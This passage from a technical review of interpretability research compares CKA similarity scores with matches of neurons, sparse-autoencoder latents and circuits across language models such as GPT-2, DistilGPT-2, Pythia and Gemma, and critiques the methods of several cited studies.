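Another way to look for shared features is to transfer an SAE from one model to another instead of matching two separately trained dictionaries. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for small and large models from the same family. They fitted a linear map plus a constant in each direction between the models' residual streams, with training that also encouraged the two maps to undo each other.

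They checked the maps by stitching the two models together. Starting in GPT-2 small and finishing in GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, about the same as the small model alone (3.07) but worse than the medium one (2.77). For Gemma 2, the combined loss was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model and 2.36 for the 9B model. A linear map therefore preserved much of the information, but less for some pairs than for others.

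Applying the small model's SAE to the large model means mapping the large model's activations down, running the SAE, and mapping the result back up. Together, these steps are equivalent to a single new SAE for the large model. For Gemma 2, the transferred SAEs left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that the smaller model has 2,304 dimensions and the larger one 3,584, so a transferred SAE can't represent anything outside a 2,304-dimensional part of the larger space.

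For the Pythia models, an SAE that started training from the transferred latents reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one that started from random weights, even counting the computation used to fit the maps. The transferred latents' directions also moved less during training than random ones did. Many of the small model's latents were evidently close to useful latents for the large one.

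Chen and colleagues then examined which features transfer well between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For each token, they multiplied a latent's activation by how much its decoder direction promotes the actual next token, then correlated this product between the original latent and its transferred version. A high correlation means the two versions fire on the same text and push the prediction the same way.

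To sort the latents into types, the researchers had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. For instance, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a latent as structural if it fired on every version of a sentence, as a latent for the last comma in a list would. They classed all other latents as semantic, including any that fired only on the fruit or only on the animals.

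Structural features transferred more consistently than semantic features, which tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, while their structural features stay similar. This division is rough, since "semantic" includes every feature that doesn't meet the test for structure.

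Steering directions that change the language of a response showed a similar split. When transferred between the two Gemma 2 models, they worked nearly as well as the target model's own directions for some languages and barely at all for others. They tended to work better for more common languages.

This method gives no match rate, but it avoids much of the disagreement between SAE runs because it uses only one dictionary. A transferred latent is computed from the large model's activations through a fitted map. If the transfer works, the large model contains the same information in linear form. An SAE trained on the large model might still divide that information differently, so a successful transfer does not imply a match.

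### A crosscoder for dense and mixture-of-experts models

Crosscoders don't need a fitted map between the models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used one to compare two small language models they had trained from scratch on the same billion tokens. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The other was a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which passes each token through only a few of several alternative sub-networks. Both had five layers and used the same number of weights per token.

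They classified a latent as shared if its shorter decoder direction was at least 60% as long as the longer one:

| Type of latent | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% |
| Dense model only | 3,226 | 14% |
| MoE model only | 910 | 4% |

In a standard crosscoder, many latents classified as shared had decoder directions with a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the standard method overestimates how much the two models share.

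But near-zero cosines are weak evidence for that conclusion because the axes of separately trained models don't correspond. Suppose the second model is an exact copy of the first with its activations rotated at random. The models share every feature, but each latent's two decoder vectors point in unrelated directions. In a layer with 500 neurons, the cosine between them would average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

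The cosine is informative for a model and its fine-tuned version because they have nearly the same axes. Comparing separately trained models requires either fitting a map between their axes first or comparing the latents' effects by steering, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did. Without such a check, the near-zero cosines are compatible with 18,940 shared features and with far fewer.

To correct the supposed overestimate, Chaudhari and colleagues designated some latents as shared in advance and gave each the same decoder direction in both models. The counts in the table come from this version. These latents have a cosine near 1 only because the method requires it, and their decoder directions have equal length, so they automatically count as shared. The 82% is therefore partly a result of the design.

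Requiring identical directions is reasonable for a fine-tuned model but is likely to cause problems here, because a feature with different directions in the two models can't fit into one reserved latent. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the settings recommended for fine-tuned models gave poor reconstructions, which they attribute to their models having been trained separately.

Some of the remaining shared latents had nearly opposite directions in the two models, with a cosine near −1. Random axes wouldn't produce that either. This may be because these latents correct the reserved ones. If a reserved latent adds direction d to both models, and another latent adds e to one model and −e to the other, the totals are d + e and d − e. Together, the two latents can represent one feature that has a different direction in each model. Nobody has tested whether this happens in practice.

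### How few studies measure both

The studies used such different criteria that their figures can't be ranked:

| Study | Unit | Criterion for a match | Reference level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Neuron | Correlation above 0.5 | None |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Group of neurons | Error of at most ε, at several values | Trained against untrained network |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Neuron | Excess correlation above 0.5, averaged over models | Random rotation |
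| Nandan and colleagues | Neuron | Excess correlation above 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 for each pair of models | Random rotation |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | SAE latent | None; average of best correlations | Second SAE, second model, random SAE |
| Lan and colleagues | SAE latent | Best correlation, then filters | Random pairing |
| Chen and colleagues | Transferred SAE latent | None; correlation of effects on predictions | Random SAE |
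| Chaudhari and colleagues | Crosscoder latent | Decoder lengths within 40% of each other | None |

None of these studies reports CKA for the networks it compares. Lan and colleagues apply SVCCA and RSA to decoder directions rather than activations. Chen and colleagues apply SVCCA to activations, but only to choose which layers to connect.

Very few studies report both CKA and matching for the same networks. The ReSi benchmark and the comparison of 35 image models by Wu and colleagues do, but they rank the measures by how well each does on a test and don't report what share of neurons match at a given CKA score. The evidence that high CKA and low match rates occur together therefore comes mostly from separate experiments on different networks.

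CKA may not have been high in all of these comparisons. In one comparison of small language models, published on an online forum, debiased CKA peaked near 0.9 between models of the same family but only near 0.2 between models of different families. Superposition could account for some of that difference, since it can lower CKA even when networks share all their features. But if scores between families are generally that low, a low match rate between two families is consistent with their CKA.

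The contrast between high CKA and few shared features is more likely to hold for models that differ only in their random starting weights, such as the GPT-2 models of Gurnee and colleagues. Only 1% to 4% of their neurons were universal, although their shared architecture and training data make a high CKA plausible. SAE latents from two separately trained Pythia models had an average best correlation of 0.73, not far below the 0.81 for two SAEs of the same model, which suggests that much of this mismatch is specific to neurons.

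## Whether shared information means shared computation

Two networks with a high CKA score but few matching neurons or latents might hold similar information and compute it with different parts. The argument for this has three steps:

1. If two networks have a high CKA score, linear readouts trained on them give similar results.
2. Similar readouts don't determine which units carry the information or how the network computed it.
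3. Two networks can therefore hold similar information but compute it with different parts.

The conclusion is only that networks can differ in this way. To show that trained networks do, researchers have to compare the computations themselves.

### What CKA implies about linear readouts

CKA turns out to be an average over readouts, as Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) showed in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Take a target z, a list with one number per input, such as 1 for every cat and −1 for every car. A readout tries to reproduce this list from a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights w that maximise

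(1/n) zᵀXw − (b/2)‖w‖²

The first term is larger when the readout rises and falls with the target. The second penalises large weights, with b setting the strength of the penalty. The best weights are w = Xᵀz/(nb), so each neuron's weight is proportional to its covariance with the target. The readout is then Xw = XXᵀz/(nb). Its value for one input is proportional to a sum of all the target values, each multiplied by the dot product between the network's activations for that input and for the target value's own input. The readout therefore depends on the network only through the Gram matrix XXᵀ, and two networks with proportional Gram matrices give proportional readouts for every target.

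If the Gram matrices differ, how well the two readouts agree depends on the target. Harvey and colleagues measure agreement as the dot product of the readouts and average it over random targets whose values have variance 1 and are uncorrelated across inputs. The average is proportional to ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩, the numerator of CKA. Normalising it by each network's average agreement with itself gives exactly the CKA score.

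The first step of the argument is therefore correct on average, but the readouts can disagree completely on particular targets. In the earlier example, two networks share one direction with variance 100 and differ in 99 directions with variance 1. If the target is the shared direction, the readouts agree perfectly. If it is one of the first network's small directions, the first network's readout reproduces it and the second's is zero. CKA is still 0.99 because readouts of high-variance directions are larger and dominate the average.

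Harvey and colleagues also show that the best and worst agreement over all targets of fixed length are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X)/2, where K_X and K_Y are the scaled Gram matrices. The worst agreement can be negative, which means that the two readouts tend to move in opposite directions. Both numbers are easy to compute, so researchers could report them alongside CKA.

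The result also depends on what counts as the best readout. If the penalty is on the size of the readout's output instead of its weights, the same average becomes CCA, which is only 0.01 in the example. The random targets are also unlike real tasks, because two nearly identical photographs are as likely to get opposite values as similar values. With 10,000 inputs and 100 neurons, even a least-squares readout would explain only about 1% of the variance of such a target. Harvey and colleagues give a more general formula for other distributions of targets and suggest fixed sets of targets might suit some comparisons better.

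The two toy networks with cats and cars illustrate the second step. For the target that separates cats from cars, both networks give the same readout up to scale, but the readout uses one neuron in the first network and two in the second. A readout is also something the researcher adds, so it shows that information is available at a layer, but not whether later layers use it or how earlier layers produced it.

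### Networks with the same CKA but different organisation

Training can also change how a network organises its neurons without changing CKA, as Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They treat each neuron as a point and place neurons that respond similarly to the inputs close together. In some networks the neurons form separate clusters, and in others they spread out evenly.

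To compare two such clouds of neurons, they use the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance:

GW² = min over π of Σ |Dₓ(i,i′) − D_Y(j,j′)|² π(i,j) π(i′,j′)

Here Dₓ and D_Y contain the distances between neurons within each network, and π is a soft matching that spreads each neuron's weight over neurons in the other network. The distance between the two networks is small if some matching pairs neurons that are close together in one with neurons that are close together in the other. Bertram and colleagues convert this distance into a similarity score, which is 1 if the two clouds of neurons have the same shape and 0 if they differ as much as the original cloud differs from a cloud collapsed to a point.

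They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Some had an extra training objective that made neurons with the same preferred digit respond alike. This produced clusters of digit specialists but kept accuracy at about 98.5%. They trained 20 networks of each kind and measured the similarity of both kinds to ordinary networks:

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
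| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| GW similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The drop in GW similarity mostly confirms that the extra objective worked as designed, so the networks' wiring and behaviour are more informative. In the second convolutional layer, a score for how strongly neurons with the same preferred digit connect to one another rose from 0.28 to 0.50. In a later layer, the overlap between the neurons that contributed to different digits fell from 0.46 to 0.41. The clustered networks classified 28% of heavily blurred images correctly, compared with 32% for the ordinary ones. Most of these differences are modest, but CKA did not reflect any of them.

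However, GW similarity doesn't measure how many neurons have a match. In the earlier example of four uncorrelated neurons and a rotated copy, no neuron has a match at a correlation of 0.7. But the four neurons are equally far apart in both networks, so a GW similarity computed directly from their activations would be 1. (Bertram and colleagues first pass the activations through several other steps, which might change this result.) The measure detects differences in how neurons group together but can miss differences in what individual neurons respond to. Bertram and colleagues don't claim that it identifies circuits.

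They also compared parts of a population with the whole. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, 5% of the neurons were enough to bring CKA and RSA close to their maximum, even when chosen at random. The scores also stayed high when the neurons came from a few tight clusters instead of the whole population. A high score therefore doesn't show that most of one network's neurons have any counterpart in the other. By contrast, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on one cortical dataset fell from 80% to 20% when the neurons came from clusters.

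### GPT-2 and its distilled copy

The researchers deliberately made the digit networks differ. Distillation is a more ordinary kind of training, in which a small student model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the twelve-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. The student began training with weights copied from every other layer of GPT-2, so it started with much the same axes, and the two models should be more likely than most pairs to share individual features.

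Debiased CKA between layers at the same relative depth, computed on 1,000 short children's stories, averaged 0.921. It was almost exactly 1 at the start of the models, about 0.97 in the middle and 0.79 near the end. Pairing layers by number instead lowered the average to 0.752.

To compare features, they ran SAEs trained on GPT-2 on the activations of both models and correlated each latent's activity in one model with its activity in the other. The table shows the average correlation for every pair of layers they tested, with layers numbered from 0:

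| GPT-2 layer | DistilGPT-2 layer | CKA | Average latent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9998 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | Not reported | 0.00 |
| 6 | 3 | Not reported | 0.53 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

At layer 0, CKA is nearly perfect but the average latent correlation is only 0.34. The last pair of layers has a lower CKA than the first but a higher latent correlation. This is one of the few cases where researchers measured both CKA and individual features on the same pair of layers.

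CKA used the average of each story's activations over all its tokens, whereas the latent correlations used individual tokens, so the two measurements differ in more than what they compare. Averaging removes most of the differences between tokens, and it may also inflate CKA. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found that the first token of a text can have such large activations that it dominates the average, whatever the text says. The stories ranged from 64 to 256 tokens, so the first token's share of the average varied by up to a factor of four. If the same happens in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, both would have a large direction that mostly reflects story length, which would make their CKA high.

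The SAEs are also a weakness. They come from the teacher, so they can't detect features that only the student has, and they may inaccurately measure features that have shifted slightly. They also don't seem to have worked as intended. An SAE is supposed to activate only a few latents at once, but at layer 0 the average number of active latents differed by 2,379 between the two models, so at least one model must have had thousands active. Under these conditions, a low correlation is weak evidence that the student lacks a feature.

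A simpler explanation for the correlation of zero is that the CKA test paired the student's layer 0 with GPT-2's layer 0, while the SAE test, which matched layers by relative depth, paired it with GPT-2's layer 1. The average CKA of 0.921 therefore can't be compared directly with the SAE results. Like PW-MCC, an average correlation is not a match rate.

### One circuit lost and another moved

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also looked for two circuits that earlier research had found in GPT-2. One identifies indirect objects. Given "Anna and Tom met at the park, and Tom threw a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". GPT-2 ranked the right name higher 94.8% of the time, but DistilGPT-2 did so only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-2 relies on attention heads in its last three layers that attend to the right name and copy it. No head in DistilGPT-2 performed this function.

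The other circuit compares years. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should predict a number above 32. DistilGPT-2 still did this well, with 87.3% accuracy compared with 94.0% for GPT-2. In GPT-2, a head in layer 9 attends to the last two digits of the first year. A head in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 had a very similar attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945. The largest contributions to the answer had also moved to layer 4.

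Neither result is a clear case of the same information computed by different parts. DistilGPT-2 has lost the ability to do the first task, a loss that CKA measured on children's stories could hardly have revealed. On the second task, it seems to do what GPT-2 does, only in an earlier layer, which would be evidence for shared computation.

Even the moved head may not do the same job in both models, because similar attention patterns don't guarantee the same function. The student head most similar to one of the name-copying heads had an attention pattern that correlated with that head's at 0.78, yet it didn't favour the right name. The usual test of function is activation patching, which copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that patching two early heads that encode the year had similar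 effects in both models, but they didn't patch the head in layer 4. They acknowledge that they haven't verified the whole circuit.

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, give more relevant evidence from an earlier comparison of the same two models. They studied a task that both models can do, continuing a sequence of numbers scattered through a text. Removing the circuit they found in each model made that model prefer the wrong answer. GPT-2's circuit included an early head that detects repeated items, but they found no head with this function in DistilGPT-2. The student tended to combine several functions in one component and to depend more heavily on fewer components. Haskins and Adams report similar patterns on the indirect-object task, which is hard to reconcile with the complete loss that Faumi and Sumanathilaka found. The two studies used different prompts and methods of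 finding circuits, which may explain the disagreement.

### Swapping features between languages

If two features play the same role, one should be able to replace the other without disturbing the model. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, on features that the same model uses in different languages. Five language models solved the same school maths problems in six languages. For each model and layer, the researchers trained a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a modified one with an extra objective that rewards similar latents for the same problem in every language.

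They then took two solutions to the same problem, such as one in German and one in French, and found the latents that were active in both. They replaced the values of these latents in the German run with those from the French run, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. They subtracted the change caused by swaps within one language, then divided the result by the number of latents swapped. A lower number means the latents are more interchangeable.

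The modified SAE raised CKA between languages at nearly every layer. (CKA here compares latent activations, not the model's own activations.) It lowered the disruption per latent at only 39 of 78 layers:

| Model | Latents shared between languages, standard SAE | Layers where the modified SAE lowered disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, two sizes | 11–62% | 25 of 25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
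| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

The language models were the same under both SAEs, so their computation did not change. CKA rose because the description of their activations changed.

Two languages can activate mostly the same SAE latents without sharing the same computation. At Gemma's layer 15, the languages had 96.5% of their active latents in common, but swapping the shared latents changed the model's top prediction 63% of the time. The overlap measures only whether latents are active. A shared latent's value can differ between languages, and its effect can depend on which other latents are active.

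A latent that is active on almost any text also counts as shared between any two texts, whatever it represents. Such latents seem to be common in Gemma. In one check with the standard SAE, values from a different maths problem were no more disruptive than values from the same problem. Shared indices mean even less between separately trained SAEs, because the numbering is arbitrary.

Dividing the disruption by the number of swapped latents can also mislead. At one Qwen layer, the modified SAE lowered the disruption per latent by 37% but more than doubled the number of shared latents, so the total disruption rose. The model's top prediction changed in 30% of cases instead of 26%. Because every swap was within one model, the experiment can't show whether features are interchangeable between two networks.

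### Moving activations between models

Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network for each pair of language models to convert the activations of one into those of the other. To test the conversion, he gave the first model a new question, converted its activations, and looked for the nearest of 20 candidate activations from the second model. For three pairs drawn from Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, the nearest candidate came from the same question 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

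He then inserted the converted activations into the second model while it was generating text and checked whether the text resembled the original question more than any of the other 19. This worked only when he inserted activations from Qwen2 into Phi-3-mini, where the text matched the right question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the activations came from another question. With Mistral-7B as the receiving model, the text never matched. Even the texts that matched rarely answered the question. After a question about the wheels on a bicycle, for instance, Phi-3-mini wrote about the number of legs animals have.

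The failures could mean that the models hold similar information but use it differently, or they could result from a poor choice of layer or the low numerical precision of the receiving models. The one success is also weak evidence, because the 30 trials covered only ten questions, three times each. CKA between these models was only 0.16 to 0.42 in the middle layers, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when CKA is high. The stitching experiments described earlier show that larger transfers can succeed, at least between models of the same family.

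### Different circuits can implement one mechanism

The strongest reason for caution about the third step is that two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and has to predict "D". They used words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a mixed control set. To find the circuit in each of five Pythia models, they used an automated method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. Three runs for each model and set of words gave 75 circuits.

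In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band had 39% of their combined connections in common, barely more than the 37% for two circuits from different bands, so the low overlap between bands did not show that the circuits were specialised. Three runs on the same band had only about a quarter of their connections in common, yet the circuits worked equally well on data from other runs. Researchers comparing circuits between two models therefore need a reference level from repeated searches within one model, as they do for SAEs.

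Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether connections found for only one band of words helped only that band. They started with the connections common to all five bands and added those found for only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Most of these extra connections were also replaceable. In all but the smallest model, the connections found for at least three of the five bands recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy.

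Swapping activations gave the same result. When the researchers replaced the activations for a prompt of rare words with those for a prompt of common words, or the reverse, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. Replacements from the same frequency band worked almost equally well. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two distinct rules, one requiring copying and the other memorised answers. The circuits for these rules differed both in their connections and in what they did.

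The one sign of specialisation was in the largest model, where circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and it didn't recur on a second task about subject-verb agreement. The results show that different connections aren't enough evidence of different mechanisms. Because every comparison was within a single model, they don't show that two separately trained models share a mechanism.

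### When similar representations limit the difference in computation

A mathematical result connects similarity between representations to similarity between algorithms. Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. When the match is only approximate, they measure the distance D between the two sets of implementations. Under several assumptions, they prove an upper and a lower bound:

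D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

The distance d between the representations is the error left after fitting the best linear map in each direction. Each κ is the largest difference between two implementations of the same interpretation. Δ limits the difference between the networks' outputs, and ω covers whatever the representations fail to capture about the implementations. Each δ measures how far a network's layers and its output are from being linear functions of each other. L is large if a small change in the circuit can cause a large change in the representation.

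The upper bound is at least κ₁ + κ₂, even if d is zero. A broad interpretation, such as "the network sorts the list", has many different implementations, so κ is large and the bound allows the algorithms to differ greatly even when the representations are similar. A more detailed interpretation has a smaller κ, so similar representations then limit how much the algorithms can differ. The lower bound implies that the algorithms must differ if d is large and the other terms are small.

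Real networks may not meet the conditions well enough for either bound to be informative. Early layers usually contain a lot of information that doesn't reach the output, which makes δ large. CKA also can't be used in place of d, because Yamins and Nayebi's networks with duplicated neurons have a CKA near zero even though a linear map connects them exactly, which makes d zero.

Sun and Toneva turn the idea into a practical test called congruity. They make variants of each model by changing components that don't matter for the task, then check whether a model is closer to its own variants than to the other model. Congruity is 0 if the model is always closer to its own variants, and 1 if it is closer to them only half the time. On the indirect-object task, for which GPT-2 and Pythia models are known to use different circuits, congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92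 within them. This fits the known difference in circuits, but models in the same family also have similar training data and architectures, which could make their representations alike whatever algorithm they use.

The test is more convincing on the task described earlier, checking a list of ten numbers, because the researchers wrote the algorithms themselves. Congruity averaged 0.43 among four programs that sort the list and only 0.01 between the sorting programs and two programs that count.

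### What would count as a different computational part

Whether two networks have different parts depends on which differences count as a change of description. A program that sorts a list and one that counts how often each number occurs hold the same information halfway through, since the sorted list and the counts can each be worked out from the other. They would count as the same computation if any map between them were allowed. Sun and Toneva cite a proof that, with no limit on the map, almost any network can be said to implement almost any algorithm. Without any maps, even reordering the neurons would create a new computation. Linear maps are a common compromise for the residual stream, but they are too permissive before a ReLU, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

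Once a researcher has chosen the level of description and the permitted maps, a claim that two networks compute something with different parts should meet these conditions:

- Both networks perform the task, including on inputs chosen to reveal shortcuts.
- The difference is larger than the difference between two SAEs, or two circuit searches, on the same network.
- Changing the part in one network has a specific effect on the output, and no corresponding change in the other network has the same effect.

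The last condition requires interventions in both networks. Removing a neuron from one model, as in the experiments on universal neurons, shows that this model uses the neuron but not what the other model does. In the first toy network, adding 2 to neuron 1 turns the representation of a white car into that of a white cat. In the second, the same change requires adding 2 to neuron 1 and subtracting 2 from neuron 2. If parts can be matched by linear maps, this is one part described in two coordinate systems, even though no single neuron in the second network can produce the change alone.

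Haskins and Adams found a head for repeated items only in GPT-2, although both models can continue the sequence, so this may well be a part that differs between them. But several of DistilGPT-2's heads might do the same job together, which a comparison of single heads would miss. One could test this by fitting a linear map between the two models, changing the signal for repeated items in GPT-2, making the corresponding change in DistilGPT-2, and checking whether their predictions shift in the same way.
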